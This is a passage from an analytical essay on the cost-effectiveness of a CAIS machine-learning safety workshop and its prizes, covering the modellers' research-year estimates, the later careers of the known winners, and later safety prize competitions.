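Research years = role × ability × (sum over 60 years of hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

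The workshop's benefit is the difference in this figure with and without the workshop, summed over all participants. The modellers reached their result in four steps.

| Step | Assumption | Benefit in research years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each participant has a 1% chance of spending 60 years on robustness instead of something irrelevant | 340 |
| 2 | A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one | 710 |
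| 3 | The modellers' own guess about changes in relevance replaces the 1% | 5,200 |
| 4 | Productivity varies, some people leave AI, and research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay | 360 |

In the first step, each participant adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 research years, so a total of 340 corresponds to about 570 participants. That number is a rough estimate and includes anyone who followed at least one complete presentation. The last step cuts the total by a factor of 14, mostly because of the time discount. Discounted at 20% a year, a 60-year career is worth about four and a half years of research done today.

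The final figure, 360 research years for $110,000, comes to about 3,300 per $1 million.

The guess in the third step matters most. It multiplies the benefit by about seven, equivalent to raising the relevance of everybody's later research by roughly 0.07. If all 570 participants were alike, four of them moving permanently from irrelevant work to research on Trojans would be enough to produce this effect. That is quite plausible, but nobody checked whether it happened. The modellers asked people who had run the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They call this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

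The result is proportional to that guess. The workshop would have produced about 36 research years with a shift of 0.007, and almost none with no shift. The modellers say that two plausible views about relevance could lead to final results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. They recommend comparing participants' research records before and after the event with those of a control group, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

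The weights for different roles are also debatable. Zhang, posting as Oliver Z, defended valuing a scientist at about ten times a PhD student, arguing that the average scientist probably has more than ten times the citations. This may be a fair measure of current output, and the modellers do raise a student's weight to about 0.67 after the PhD. But they also count each professor as ten scientists. Although they assume the workshop shifts professors' research only very slightly, much of its estimated benefit therefore comes from professors, who are probably the hardest people to move to a new subject.

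For comparison, the modellers estimated that CAIS would get 84 research years by paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on Trojans for one year. That is 170 per $1 million, which makes the workshop look about 20 times better. Zhang explained that the scientist's year counts about 100 times as much because the subject is ten times as relevant and the scientist ten times as able as average. A reader commenting on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a companion analysis, could not find the factor of ten for ability in the published parameter files.

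The comparison is also biased in the workshop's favour, because the modellers assume that the scientist's benefit ends with the funding but that someone who attended a talk keeps a slightly better research agenda for life. A scientist who has spent a year on Trojans seems at least as likely to continue that work. Even without correcting for this, the two options would be equal if the workshop's effect on relevance were a twentieth of the modellers' guess, a value well within their range of uncertainty.

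The modellers' estimate for a hypothetical workshop with $75,000 less in awards is a better guide to the prizes themselves. They estimate that it would cost $35,000 and produce 250 research years. By that estimate, the last $75,000 of prize money added 110 research years, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the average for the whole workshop. In the model, bigger prizes help only by attracting more participants. The modellers set the strength of that effect very informally and advise readers to be sceptical of it. They also did not separate the best paper awards from the risk analysis awards.

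Independent estimates are unlikely to appear soon. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a forum post about evaluating AI safety charities, argued that large funders have little reason to publish their own analyses, since they will get their money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. In April 2026 another commenter, from the funding platform Manifund, mentioned a published analysis of AI safety YouTubers but had no similar work planned.

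### Paying people to write about extinction

According to the 2023 analysis, CAIS "gave awards to researchers who wrote an existential risk analysis" in an appendix. This is the best public evidence that the organisers made some of these awards, although no recipient is known. It also makes it less likely that CAIS dropped them to save money after FTX collapsed.

The modellers did not expect entrants to choose more relevant subjects for their workshop papers. They thought it plausible that writing the analysis and attending a workshop would slightly change what people worked on afterwards.

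The prizes may not have brought researchers into safety work. An author with a finished robustness paper could add an appendix about extinction for a chance at some of the $50,000, then never think about the subject again. The research itself would not have had to change, and most readers skip appendices. A template like the X-Risk Sheet makes the page easier to write, even without conviction. The people who wrote the best analyses had probably read the arguments already, so the money may have gone mainly to those who least needed recruiting.

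Even an author who only wants the money has to work out how the arguments apply to a particular paper, which takes more thought than sitting through a talk. The offer did not require agreement, so a sceptic could have engaged with the arguments and found them weak. Even a reluctant author would have served CAIS's aim of making the arguments widely known.

The awards therefore had a reasonable chance of making authors familiar with the arguments, but a much smaller chance of changing what they worked on. Testing this would require a list of recipients and a check of whether they later discussed existential risk in papers for which nobody offered a prize.

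The scheme would also work less well today. The 2022 deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release, so most authors presumably wrote their own analyses. An author in 2026 could have a language model fill in the whole form in a minute and would learn very little from doing so.

### The known winners before and after

The Oxford paper did not come from newcomers. Skalse had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a widely read paper on how a trained model could develop goals of its own, with four others. According to the University of Oxford, all four Oxford winners belonged to the Oxford Control & Verification research group. Griffin and Abate later worked with two others on *Games for AI Control* (2024), about how to deploy AI models safely even if they may be trying to cause harm. This topic is closer to existential risk than the side effects in their winning paper, but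 they were already in the field when they won.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the workshop version of the Go paper (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), also had co-authors who were already involved in AI safety. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had been warning about advanced AI for years and had published a book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. Gleave had already co-founded FAR AI, which has stayed in the field. In 2026 it held an alignment workshop in Seoul and another workshop, with CAIS, on verifying AI systems.

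Rando's case is less clear. Three months before the award, Rando announced a publication on gender bias. In March 2023 Rando accepted a PhD position at ETH Zurich, and later that year helped run two competitions on the security of language models. One was about finding Trojans, the subject of CAIS's own challenge, and the other was about stopping a model from revealing a secret. This looks like the career the organisers hoped for. But Tramèr, one of Rando's two supervisors, had co-written the winning paper with Rando, so their collaboration began before the prize and could easily have led to the PhD without it.

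Hou is probably the best example of a newcomer who stayed. A year after the ethics paper, Hou was the second author of *GPQA* (2023), a set of science questions so difficult that skilled non-experts get most of them wrong even with web access. The questions are partly meant for studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a central problem in alignment.

AE Studio, which builds software for clients, came from furthest outside safety research. In its essay about the award, the company wrote that its mission now included "paying close attention to the existential risk posed by misaligned artificial general intelligence". It also planned to evaluate neglected approaches to reducing that risk and perhaps contribute to them. The essay is partly an advertisement, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but the company followed through in December 2023 by publishing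 an alignment research agenda built around neglected approaches. The company's plans don't show whether Perez and Ribeiro themselves continued in safety research.

At least two of the five known awards went to teams with established safety researchers. This is expected, since the best papers on a subject usually come from people who already work on it. A best paper prize can still help with recruitment if it makes the subject look respectable to others, but most of the people recruited this way would not appear on a list of winners.

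### Why the careers prove little

Nobody knows what Hou, Rando or AE Studio would have done without a prize. All three had chosen a safety subject and finished a paper before they won, so the award itself could only have influenced their later work. The offer of prizes in July might have encouraged them to enter, but none of them has said so publicly.

Interest in the safety of language models grew quickly in the year after ChatGPT's release, so people who had just written about prompt injection or image filters would have found jobs, collaborators and attention even without an award.

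The known winners are also a skewed sample, because they or their institutions publicised the awards, and people are more likely to do that if they want to be associated with safety research. The other five winners may have left the subject. Most of the authors who won nothing may have left too. If they instead stayed at the same rate as the winners, the prizes made no difference to whether people stayed.

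The organisers could have run a better test by comparing the winners with authors whose papers only just missed an award. The two groups would have been similar in ability and interest, so a difference in their later work would be some evidence of an effect. With only ten winning papers, though, the effect would have to be very large to stand out from chance. The comparison would also measure only the effect of winning a prize. To measure the effect of offering prizes, the organisers would have needed a similar workshop without them.

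### Later prizes

CAIS does not seem to have held the workshop again. It lists the workshop only among its past projects, and *AISN #28* (2023), its review of that year's work, mentions no second edition. The review does describe ML safety socials at ICML and NeurIPS, each with roughly 300 researchers, and a new Trojan competition with more than 125 teams.

CAIS repeated the social and the Trojan challenge but not the workshop. The 2023 estimate does not explain this choice, because the modellers had ranked the social first per dollar, the workshop second and the Trojan challenge a distant third. CAIS may have cared more about how much work each event took, or about the Trojan research itself, but it has not published its reasons.

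Money was probably not the obstacle at first. Open Philanthropy made a $5,160,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, 2022). The grant was for general support, so CAIS could have used it for the workshop awards. Open Philanthropy recommended another $4,025,729 for 2023, then $1,866,559 in October of that year as an "exit grant", a final payment funders make when they end their support.

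The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) continued to offer prizes for other work. It describes SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, as having five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000. The $250,000 total is two and a half times the workshop's pool. SafeBench is similar in subject to the benchmark competition that CAIS cancelled after FTX failed.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $30,000 to Virtue AI, an AI security company, for research prizes at a NeurIPS 2024 competition on the safety of language models and agents. Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but the grant description does not require entrants to discuss those risks. SafeBench's published summary lists no separate prize for discussing them either. Both competitions pay for safety research itself, as the best paper awards did, and neither appears to have revived the idea of paying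 ML researchers to write about extinction.
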